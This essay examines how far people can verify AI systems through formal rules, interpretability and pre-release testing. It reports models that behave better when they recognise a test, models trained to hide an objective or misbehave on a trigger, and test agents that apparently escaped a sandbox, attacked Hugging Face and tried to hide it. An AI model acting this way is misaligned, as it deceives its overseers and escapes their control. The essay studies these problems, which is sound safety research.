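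### Formal Raising

Model raising provides no way to check which values the model has absorbed. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes adding explicit rules that a computer can check, both during the model's education and when it acts. Each rule has a priority. In the paper's example, protecting life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, respecting people's autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. Developers can also declare a rule hard, as with non-discrimination in the example. An action that breaks a hard rule ranks below any action that breaks no hard rule.

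For every possible action a and every rule i, the program needs a value vᵢ(a), which is 1 if the action breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. It adds up these values at each priority level. Then it compares two actions from the highest level downwards and chooses the one with fewer violations at the first level where their totals differ.

The table shows three answers an AI assistant could give to an attacker who asks where somebody is hiding. Drechsler and Plump compare the first two, and the third is an addition to their comparison.

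| Answer | Protection of life (100) | Truthfulness (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 1 | 0 |
| Give a false location | 0 | 1 |
| Refuse to answer | 0 | 0 |

The false location ranks above the truth because the two answers already differ at level 100. Nobody had to write an exception that permits lying to save a life, and the program still records the lie as a violation. If refusing really endangers nobody, it breaks neither rule and ranks above both answers. The outcome therefore depends on which answers the system considers.

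The priorities only set an order, so one violation at level 100 outweighs any number at level 50. If the program counts even a remote danger to life as a violation, it will accept any amount of lying to avoid it. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that such an order may be too rigid. When two actions tie at every level, the program reports that the rules do not decide between them. A teacher can then settle the case and turn it into a new rule or lesson. Other checked cases can become training examples.

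How much the rules guarantee depends on how developers use them. If the program screens every action before the system carries it out, it works like the filter that Melo and colleagues proposed. The system then won't break the rules while an acceptable alternative is available. If developers only use the program's verdicts as training examples, the guarantee doesn't carry over to the network, which may learn something other than the rules. Drechsler and Plump concede that current techniques can't realistically verify the inner workings of an arbitrary language model. They would apply the rules to things such as its use of tools and memory.

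The program also cannot recognise manipulation or harm. Something else must examine the situation and supply each 0 or 1, and if one of these values is wrong, the program can choose the wrong action even when it compares them correctly. Drechsler and Plump have written the comparison program and tried it on invented cases, but they have not yet raised a model with it.

A sequel, *Secure Formal Raising* (2026), considers who may change the lessons. It proves that, under its assumptions, only a confirmed teacher can alter the teaching policy, and a computer search of more than 72 million steps found no violation. However, the search did find that a web page could prompt a pupil to use a tool if the pupil had a valid permit, because no rule covered the source of the instruction. A further rule closed this gap. People can evidently verify parts of the teaching process even if they can't verify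 the pupil, though they may again forget to specify something.

### From the limits of verification to teaching

None of these proposals rests mainly on the claim that nobody can verify a finished network. Turing wanted to save labour, and Aydin and colleagues want values that are harder to remove. Drechsler and Plump come closest, since they accept that the network itself is beyond present methods and build checks around it. An argument that leads from the limits of verification to teaching needs four premises:

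1. Nobody can check the finished system well enough before people use it.
2. People can check each small change while the system develops.
3. A value that the system learns early persists as its abilities grow.
4. Errors show while people can still correct them.

If all four premises are true, teaching a system in small steps gives people a kind of assurance that they could not get by inspecting the result. All four are questions of fact, although the answer to the first also depends on which property people want to check and how confident they need to be. The conclusion also requires a value judgement that the system is worth the remaining risk. The limits of verification favour teaching only if the other premises also hold. Somebody who accepts only that the finished system cannot be checked might decide not to use it for anything serious, as Boiten recommends, or to turn what it has learned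 into ordinary code, as Tegmark and Omohundro do.

The argument has the form of a mathematical induction. If the first system is safe, and every lesson turns a safe system into another safe one, then all the later systems are safe. The first system may be easy to show safe, because it can do too little to cause much harm. But this kind of safety disappears as the system becomes more capable. Checking that a lesson has left its conduct unchanged is therefore not enough. After a chemistry lesson, for example, the system may be able to design a poison, and conduct that was good enough before may no longer be good enough.

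It also isn't always easier to check a change than to check a whole system. For the simplified transformers studied by Bergsträßer and colleagues, comparing two versions is as hard as checking one. A small change to the weights can have a large effect on some inputs. It helps that testers know what the lesson was about and can ask the same questions before and after it, but they are less likely to notice a side effect on a subject nobody thought was related.

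Small risks also add up over many lessons, as they do over many steps in an imperfect world model. If each of 200 lessons has an independent 1 per cent chance of introducing a fault that the tests miss, the chance of finishing the course without any such fault is about 13 per cent. This figure is realistic if the teacher checks each lesson only once, but pessimistic if the teacher keeps testing and can still make corrections, because later tests may catch some of the faults.

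Aydin and colleagues hope for models that could not even function without their values. This is an advantage if the values are right, but it also makes a wrong value hard to remove. The argument for teaching depends on good values lasting and bad ones staying open to correction, but a training procedure that embeds whatever comes first will embed both. A teacher might respond by making willingness to accept correction one of the earliest lessons, but this works only if that lesson lasts.

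Gradual teaching relies on errors showing in time to be corrected, but some abilities might appear too suddenly for a teacher to react, and some mistakes might leave nobody able to try again.

### What a good upbringing works on

In his 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to child machines on the grounds that the effect of an upbringing depends on what is already built into the learner. A family can raise a baby and a goldfish in the same loving home, for example, but only the baby will learn to talk. The essay's title refers to a television story in which a spaceship captain pulls a control lever out of an alien ship and finds that it also works in his own. Yudkowsky thought kind parents were like this lever, because they have their effect through complicated machinery that evolution has given children.

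His main example is an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather. It needs all the genes of an animal that always has a thick coat, plus others that detect the cold and link it to the growth of fur. The cold triggers the growth, but the instructions for making fur are in the genes. Similarly, a child who becomes kind when treated kindly needs more built-in structure than one who would be kind in any case. A machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips lacks that structure, so raising it kindly will not change its goal. Yudkowsky concludes that a programmer who does not know how to make a machine kind certainly doesn't know how to make one that a good upbringing will turn kind.

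Turing cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But Keller had a human brain, so her case shows only that a pupil can learn without sight or hearing. John McCarthy, who had defended the feasibility of missile-defence software, also came to doubt Turing's comparison of a child's mind to a blank notebook. In a 1999 essay that Muehlenbein describes, he argued that children are probably born with ways of interpreting the world, such as expecting an object to still exist when it is out of sight.

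Developmental psychologists have looked for something similar in moral learning. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that most of the 18-month-olds they tested would help a stranger, for example by handing back a marker he had dropped and could not reach. The children helped without praise or reward, and they seldom handed the marker back when he had thrown it down on purpose. This suggests that children are ready to help before anyone could have explained why they should, although by that age other people have been helping them for a year and a half.

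Studies of younger babies are less clear. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom found that nearly all the 6- and 10-month-olds in their experiment reached for a puppet-like figure that had helped another up a hill rather than one that had pushed it down. In a study published in 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the experiment with 567 babies, and only about half chose the helper, as expected by chance. Researchers therefore cannot yet say which moral preferences, if any, babies have in their first months.

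Differences between children support the objection better. Grazyna Kochanska followed a group of children from toddlerhood and reported in 1997 that gentle discipline was associated with a stronger conscience in temperamentally fearful children. In fearless children it made little difference, and a warm, responsive relationship with the mother mattered more. These are correlations, and other differences between the families may explain them. But if two children can respond so differently to the same treatment, we have little reason to expect a neural network to respond as either of them does. Teachers of machines would have to find out by experiment which lessons work, rather than rely on what has worked with children.

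### Characters learned from human writing

Yudkowsky's essay assumes, reasonably for 2008, that programmers would have to write any human-like response into a machine line by line. A language model instead learns from text that records how people respond to kindness, insults, promises and betrayal. To predict what a character in a novel will say after a friend has lied to her, the model has to capture something of how people react to lies. It may therefore acquire from human writing some of the responses that evolution gave to children.

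On this account, a pretrained model can produce many human-like characters, and later teaching selects one and refines it. Anthropic set out a version of this idea in 2026 under the name "persona selection model". It is similar to the "mixture of personas" that Aydin and colleagues complain of, except that here the mixture is useful to the teacher. Turing's point about information shows why this would matter. Picking one character out of a thousand takes only about ten yes-or-no answers, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while building one from nothing in the same way would take an enormous number. If the pretrained model can already produce the character, a fairly small amount of teaching could have a large effect.

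Yudkowsky has not accepted that modern training removes the problem. In a published conversation with the writer Scott Alexander, he said that raising a child triggers specific, complicated mechanisms, and that people should not expect the same result from AI built in anything like the present way. He and Nate Soares repeat the objection in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that a model can imitate a human trait without having it, just as an AI that imitates a drunk person does not become drunk.

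For some purposes the difference may not matter. If a model plays a considerate doctor in every conversation, its patients receive considerate answers, whatever is going on inside the model. The difference does matter if the model stops playing the part in situations unlike any in its training, or if something other than the character determines what it does. Reinforcement learning could also reward habits that no human character in the training text had, such as exploiting an error in the automatic check that scores the model's work. Even a perfectly human character would not necessarily be safe, since human writing contains many cruel and deceitful people.

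It is also unproved that teaching selects the character the teacher has in mind. Suppose the lessons have to separate an honest character from one that is honest only when it expects someone to check. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them after the lessons are:

odds after = odds before × P(answers | honest) / P(answers | pretending)

If both characters would give the same answers in every lesson, the fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change, even after a thousand lessons. The two can be told apart only in a situation where they would behave differently, such as one where the pretender wrongly believes nobody is checking. Parents face this difficulty too, but they start with better odds because they know how other people's children have usually turned out.

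## How much of a trained network can be understood

An honest model and one that only pretends to be honest may give the same answers in every lesson, but if they would behave differently elsewhere, they must differ internally. A teacher who could find that difference would not have to rely on the answers alone. An inspector who could find it could also check a finished network, which would weaken the case for teaching it gradually. Interpretability researchers have tried to explain the behaviour of networks from their internal workings, in networks ranging from about a thousand weights to many billions.

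### Adding numbers with angles

The best-known success is a small network that adds numbers as on a clock face. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sums that wrap round at 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly too. They then worked out its method from its more than 200,000 weights.

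On an ordinary clock, 9 lies 270 degrees from the top and 5 lies at 150 degrees. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees, so the hand points to 2. The network does much the same on a dial with 113 positions:

1. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the angle as a cosine and a sine, and does the same for b.
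2. It adds the two angles with the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This is 1 when c is the right answer.
4. It does all this for five frequencies at once (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the five results. The answer with the highest total wins.

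With a single frequency, a small error could make a wrong answer score highest. When k = 1, for example, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is one too high scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is one too high scores about −2. Because 113 is prime, no wrong answer can reach 5, so the procedure is correct for every pair.

The network follows this procedure only approximately. It produces about 1.4 million scores, one for each pair and each possible answer, and a formula with five coefficients accounts for 95 per cent of the variation among them. Nanda and colleagues also tested their explanation by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly hurt performance, and removing almost everything else improved it. They could replace 433 of the 512 units in the main hidden layer with simple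 formulas without losing accuracy. The other 79 units did not fit such formulas as well.

An inspector can certify the network without this analysis, because a computer can run all 12,769 pairs in moments. The analysis matters because it shows that people can recover an unfamiliar algorithm from a network's weights. Nanda and colleagues caution that it took a lot of manual effort, and that larger models use many more circuits on much harder tasks.

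### Explanations that later needed correction

Similar networks can learn to multiply with wrap-around, but for some time their method looked far messier, because analysts found every frequency in it rather than the few that the addition network used. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysts' tool, a version of the Fourier transform suited to addition. A version suited to multiplication shows only a few frequencies.

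The network converts multiplication into addition by treating each number as a power of a fixed base. With wrap-around at 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. So researchers who find no readable structure in a network may only be looking at it in the wrong way.

Researchers can also believe too soon that an explanation is complete. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes addition with wrap-around. Chughtai and colleagues explained these networks in 2023. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues found gaps in both and offered a broader one. All three teams had worked carefully, and their explanations fitted the evidence available at the time.

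An explanation of one network also does not automatically apply to another. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers had found that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms, even for modular addition. An inspector who understood one network would still have to check whether another worked the same way.

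### From an explanation to a proof

One way to test an explanation of a network is to see how much it helps in proving how accurate the network is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method called compact proofs, in which a checking program takes a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, then calculates an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. The better the explanation, the higher the guaranteed accuracy, and the less computation the proof should need.

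Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each transformer has about 8,000 weights and has to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Its single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so a number that is larger by five gets nearly 500 times as much. The network then copies the number that received the most attention. On average, the networks answer correctly for 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

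The simplest proof consists of running the network on every input. A shorter one relies on information having only three routes through the network: one determines where the attention head attends, one copies, and one bypasses the head. This means that if the network is right on certain simplified versions of an input, it must also be right on the original. The simplified versions of 10, 25, 40, 7 keep the largest number and the last one, and use at most one other number in the remaining places, as in 40, 25, 25, 7. This leaves the checker far fewer cases to try. Even shorter proofs also use the rule about attention, which lets the checker treat many small numbers together.

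| Basis of the proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input, with no explanation | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The three routes through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The routes and the rule about attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder approximations of two of the routes | 2 million | 28.3% |

The networks were equally accurate throughout, and only the accuracy that could be proved fell. A proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. The rule about attention captures the main pattern in the relevant weights, which is about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the remainder is not zero. Proofs of the same kind gave better guarantees for networks that fitted the rule more closely.

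The parts of a network that an explanation leaves out become a serious problem when they combine. Suppose an explanation omits 100 small terms, each between −0.1 and 0.1. If they are independent, they will mostly cancel, and their total will usually be less than 1. But a proof that relies only on those bounds must allow for a total as large as 10, which may be enough to change the answer. Gross and colleagues found that their worst-case estimate of such errors could be orders of magnitude larger than the real error, even in a one-layer network. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

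With the second proof, an inspector could certify that a typical network in the study names the largest number on at least 95 per cent of all inputs, but the proof would not cover the remaining 790,000 or so. The task is also unusually easy to specify, since everyone agrees which of four numbers is the largest. These networks are small enough to check by brute force, so the shorter proofs show how the method behaves but do not yet certify anything that could not be certified before.

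Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates that treat unexplained errors as typical. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their project, pursues this idea. In 2026 it drew attention to networks with fewer than 1,500 weights that still lack a full explanation. These are much smaller than the addition network and the networks that find the largest number, so size alone does not determine how hard a network is to explain. Neither the scale of modern AI nor the messiness of human language accounts for the failure to explain them. The angles in the addition network form an unusually regular pattern, and a much smaller network may have nothing as regular.

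### The cost of finding the right parts

In a larger network, an inspector would first have to find the circuit responsible for a behaviour. One common way to test a candidate circuit is to switch off the rest of the network and see whether the output stays the same. A network with 512 units has 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible sets of units, so nobody can test them all.

In 2024 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how much computation such searches need. They proved that many natural versions of the problem, including finding the smallest sufficient circuit, are intractable in the worst case, and that many of these are intractable even to approximate. Like the theorems on verification, these results don't show that the networks companies train are among the hard cases.

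Adolfi and colleagues also found that some less ambitious searches are easy. Suppose an inspector lists the 512 units in any order and switches them off from the top. The network gives its original output with every unit on, and we can assume it doesn't with all of them off, so at some point switching off one more unit must change the original output to a different one. The inspector can find such a point in about nine tests by repeatedly halving the part of the list that contains it. The units still on just before that point are a sufficient circuit, and at least one of them is indispensable to it.

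That circuit may still contain hundreds of units that do nothing useful, and a different order might produce another circuit. The network may also have a backup route to the same output. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that reports removing a circuit for deception when a backup route still produces the behaviour. To certify that a behaviour is gone, an inspector has to rule out every such route, which is much harder than finding one.

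### Circuit tracing in large models

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for large language models. Units in these models can each serve many concepts, which makes them hard to interpret, so circuit tracing builds a more readable substitute for part of the model. Sawant and Krejčí explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) that the method replaces the layers where most of this mixing occurs with transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to produce nearly the same outputs as the original layers, but from a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Michael Jordan or sport.

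The researchers run the model on one prompt and note which features are active. They then calculate how strongly each contributes to later features and to the next word, and draw the strongest connections as a graph. Where the transcoders fail to reproduce the original values, the graph contains an error term that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it does not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. The researchers test the graph by changing features in the original model.

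In one of Anthropic's examples, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked out the state as an intermediate step rather than memorising the whole answer.

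In another example, the model correctly added 36 and 59, using one route to estimate the size of the sum and another to find its last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used. Barez and colleagues conclude that inspectors should treat a model's explanations of itself as hypotheses to test against its internal workings.

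Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which doesn't mean that they understood a quarter of the model. They said that the method captures only a fraction of the model's total computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the resulting circuits. A model working on a long task may produce many thousands of words, and most methods of this kind explain only one word at a time.

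A successful graph could let an inspector certify that a certain intermediate step influenced a certain answer, but not that the model takes the same step for other prompts. Barez and colleagues describe another difficulty, the proxy fidelity problem. Two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, so the substitute may lack some of the original's circuits or contain extra ones. Inspectors who find no sign of deception in the transcoders therefore can't rule it out in the model.

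Other methods translate a model's internal values into words without building a substitute for its layers. The logit lens, for example, treats the values from an intermediate layer as if they were the final ones, which gives a list of the words the model would favour if it stopped there. Work by Gurnee and colleagues, published in July 2026, studies representations that can be put into words, and Barez and colleagues count it among the methods that present a model's internal state as a distribution over words. Such methods can show an inspector a concept that never appears in the model's answer, and further experiments can test whether the model uses it. But a network may use some concepts that have no name in any human language, and a list of words could miss or misrepresent them.

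Simpler readings of internal values can also be useful. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on models that other researchers had trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. A simple classifier of the models' internal values could predict almost perfectly when they would misbehave. But those researchers knew that the fault existed, and an inspector usually does not know what to look for.

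### Networks trained to be readable

Developers can train a network that is easier to explain, instead of explaining an ordinary one after training. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described language models in which training forces nearly all the weights to be zero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which a person can follow.

One of their tasks was to close a piece of quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the sparse model, one unit detects the opening mark and another distinguishes the two kinds. An attention head then carries this information to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark. The model could still do the task when the researchers disabled everything outside this circuit, but not when they disabled only the circuit.

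An inspector can conclude from such a pair of tests that the circuit is both sufficient and necessary for the task on the inputs tried, but the tests do not prove this for every input. Such proofs might be easier for sparse networks, which have fewer connections through which unexplained errors could add up, but compact proofs have so far worked only on very simple tasks.

Gao and colleagues found that making a model's weights sparser makes its circuits easier to read but reduces its ability. Larger models offer a better combination of ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. They estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. No company is likely to use that much extra computation for a leading commercial model, though it might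 for a small component with an important job. Gao and colleagues also reported early results from using sparse models to explain ordinary ones, but an inspector who relied on this method would face the proxy fidelity problem again.

Unlike in guaranteed safe AI, nobody specifies in advance what the network must do. Barez and colleagues say it is still unclear whether such designs can lead to complete understanding.

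### Complete explanation or useful parts

Researchers disagree about whether to keep pursuing complete explanations. Neel Nanda, who worked out the addition network's algorithm, now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 he and his team argued for what they call pragmatic interpretability. They think people can make AI safer without fully understanding it, and that researchers should choose practical tasks and measure whether a method helps with them. One such task is finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. The team is willing to use a method that ignores the model's internal workings if it does better.

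This approach lets researchers find out when they are wrong, because a team either finds the hidden goal or fails. A graph of features, by contrast, may look convincing without being useful. Interpretability has sometimes compared poorly with simpler methods. Barez and colleagues report that plain written instructions often change a model's behaviour more effectively than interventions on its internal values. They also cite a study in which AI agents investigating other models gained no clear benefit from current interpretability tools.

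Leo Gao, who worked on the sparse models, defends the more ambitious aim. Its supporters argue that partial understanding can't rule out a hidden fault in a future, more capable system, because the fault may lie in the part nobody has explained. They accept that present methods fall far short. Gao proposes to start with loose standards for what counts as a good explanation and tighten them as the methods improve. One standard is whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, as in the quotation-mark example.

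A partial explanation may be enough to confirm that a fault is present or to choose where to test next. But to certify that a model has no harmful goal, an inspector needs to know that the unexplained part contains none. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception. Such a circuit could still be in the other 70 per cent. A real team would be worse off, because nobody can reliably measure how much of a large model's computation an explanation covers.

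Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that inspectors state exactly where they looked. For example, they might report finding no deception circuit among the 10% of connections with the largest measured influence on the output. This is a much weaker claim than saying no such circuit exists, but other people can check it.

Understanding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. Researchers can sometimes change a model's behaviour by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to its internal values. A pattern that works on one set of examples may fail on slightly different ones, and the user gets no warning when it does. Barez and colleagues note that many researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. They think interpretability should be one of several protections, alongside behavioural tests and safeguards such as filters.

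Some obstacles may grow as models change. Many current language models divide parts of their layers into "experts", sometimes 256 or more, and use only a few for each word. If an inspector alters one internal value to see its effect, the alteration may also change which experts the model uses later on, which makes the effect hard to interpret. A capable model might also learn to represent information in ways its inspectors cannot read, particularly if developers train it to avoid setting off their monitors.

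People cannot examine millions of features by hand, so many researchers hope that AI can explain them. Usually, one language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and suggests what the feature represents. A second model uses that description to predict how active the feature will be on new passages, and a program compares the predictions with the real values. This can produce a very large number of descriptions quickly, but if the first model has a blind spot, the same mistake may appear in all of them.

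Barez and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of the descriptions, for example 5 per cent, and testing some of them by altering the features they describe. Such a sample gives a good estimate of how often the descriptions are wrong. But if safety depends on a single feature out of a million, a 5 per cent sample will miss it 19 times out of 20.

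## What tests before release can establish

Most of the evidence developers have about a model before its release comes from running it, which they can do even if they cannot explain how it works. Testers need a very large number of trials to show that failures are rare, even under ideal conditions. Conditions are seldom ideal with capable models, because these models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it.

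### How many successes a low failure rate requires

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, giving the 3/n formula. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in ten million uses, a tester needs about 30 million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47 million trials. If people use the model a billion times a day, a failure rate of one in ten million still allows 100 failures daily.

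Aircraft controls have to meet stricter standards. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined what it would take to demonstrate them by testing. A system that fails once in a billion hours runs for about 114,000 years, on average, before its first failure. Testers with one copy would have to run it for three times as long without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is that low. Running ten thousand copies side by side would cut the 114,000 years to about eleven, but Butler and Finelli noted that engineers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems.

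AI developers can run far more tests. A million copies of a chatbot would accumulate a billion hours of testing in six weeks. But somebody has to judge the results, and Butler and Finelli warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. A person who judged one answer a minute would need about 250 working years to judge 30 million, so developers use other models as judges. Testers can compensate for a judge that misses a random fifth of the failures by running a quarter more trials, but no number of trials will reveal a kind of failure that the judge always misses.

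Correcting bugs as they appear becomes impractical when a program must be extremely reliable, because the remaining bugs cause failures too rarely for testers to find. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time. After the first correction, one program failed on 98 per cent of its inputs, and after the sixth it failed on fewer than one in a thousand. If progress had continued at the same rate, the program would have met a standard of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions after 23 corrections. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that testers trying ten inputs a second would need about 340,000 years to find it.

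This limits the method of testing in use that Parnas described, and it equally limits a teacher who corrects a machine's mistakes one by one. Frequent mistakes disappear quickly, but rare ones may never occur in a lesson.

Specialists in software reliability have largely accepted these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. The levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest", according to Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, though they are enough for a program that drafts letters.

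### The conditions behind the formula

The 3/n formula holds only if the trials are independent, the probability of failure stays constant, and the trials resemble real use. Butler and Finelli made the same assumptions, and pointed out that a failure rate that changes over time would require even more testing.

A capable model can break each condition. A thousand AI agents that can read one another's messages are not a thousand independent trials, because one agent's bad idea can spread to the rest. An agent that keeps notes may become more or less reliable as it works. A model may also behave well until a particular circumstance arises, as do models that researchers have trained with hidden triggers. Barez and colleagues therefore think that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deception. If the tests never include the triggering circumstance, even a million successes provide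 no evidence of how the model will behave in it.

Großmann cites a more general result from 2026, Agarwal's proof that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify a system's alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. Whatever tests a system has passed, another system could give the same answers and fail on other inputs. Random sampling from real use would avoid this problem, but testers cannot sample conversations that haven't happened yet.

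### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's model o3 to consider a set of written principles against deception before acting. In a joint study published in September 2025, they reported that its rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across a wide range of tests. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, itself made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model does not expect a test.

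Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same month with a system card, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model showed awareness of being tested about 13 per cent of the time, much more often than earlier models. It did so by challenging the testers or refusing to answer, and it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. Anthropic's researchers also found that the model's internal features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed these features, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

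Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of its tests as tests, and never misbehaves in those. Then n tests count as only (1 − r)n trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 3/((1 − r)n). With 3,000 passed tests and r at 13 per cent, the limit rises only from one in 1,000 to one in 870. With r at 99 per cent, the same tests count as only 30 trials, and the limit is one in ten. Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume that the unrecognised tests are typical. The alarming situations that matter most, such as an opportunity to blackmail somebody, may be the easiest to recognise as staged.

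The figure of 13 per cent counts only what the model put into words, so the real r may have been higher. The suppression experiment gives a better idea of how much recognition mattered. With the features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition explained part of its improvement but not all. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test makes the model pay more attention to its ethical principles, without any wish to fool the tester. Even then, the tests would overstate how well the model behaves when it does not think it is being tested.

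Newer models have made the problem worse. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier. Zvi concludes that later models in the series will be aware of every test unless OpenAI changes course. That goes further than the quoted finding, which compares two models and doesn't show how often either recognises a test without saying so.

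Publishing the details of a test may also spoil it. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, who further trained models on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Descriptions of tests are common on the internet, where developers collect much of their pretraining text, so a model's score could rise without any change in its behavior outside the tests.

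Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by using real work instead of invented scenarios. OpenAI did something similar with its model for long tasks, replaying a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitoring system in place. The monitor caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor. Such a replay measures how well the monitor handles known faults, but not how well it would handle faults that nobody has noticed.

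### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can also test the inspectors by giving them a model with a fault planted by someone else. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described such an experiment in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the automatic scorers used in reinforcement learning, by exploiting the scorers' errors. The training text included invented documents describing 52 such errors, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting most of these errors. It then exploited the rest as well, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective rather than separate habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal the objective.

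Four teams who did not know the objective had up to three days to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and search its training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed.

An outside inspector with no more access than a customer is therefore in a weak position, although four teams are too few to show how much access to the weights helped and how much access to the data did. The task was also easier than a real inspection because the teams knew there was something to find and the training data contained documents that openly described the scorers' errors. There might be no such documents if an objective arose by accident.

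Later work supports this caution. In July 2025 Anthropic had AI agents investigate the same model. A single agent identified the objective in 13 per cent of its attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the exercise to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. Behaviour learned from invented documents was easier to expose than behaviour learned from demonstrations. The investigating agent did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts, and gained less from tools for reading the model's internal workings. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind favours practical tests of this kind.

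The value of a clean result also depends on how common hidden objectives are and what share of them inspectors find. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and inspectors find three-quarters of these objectives with no false alarms. If they find nothing in a model, the probability that it has a hidden objective falls from 10 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. But nobody knows how often hidden objectives arise by accident in ordinary training, or what share of these accidental objectives inspectors would find.

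### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* adds that they tried to hide what they had done. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

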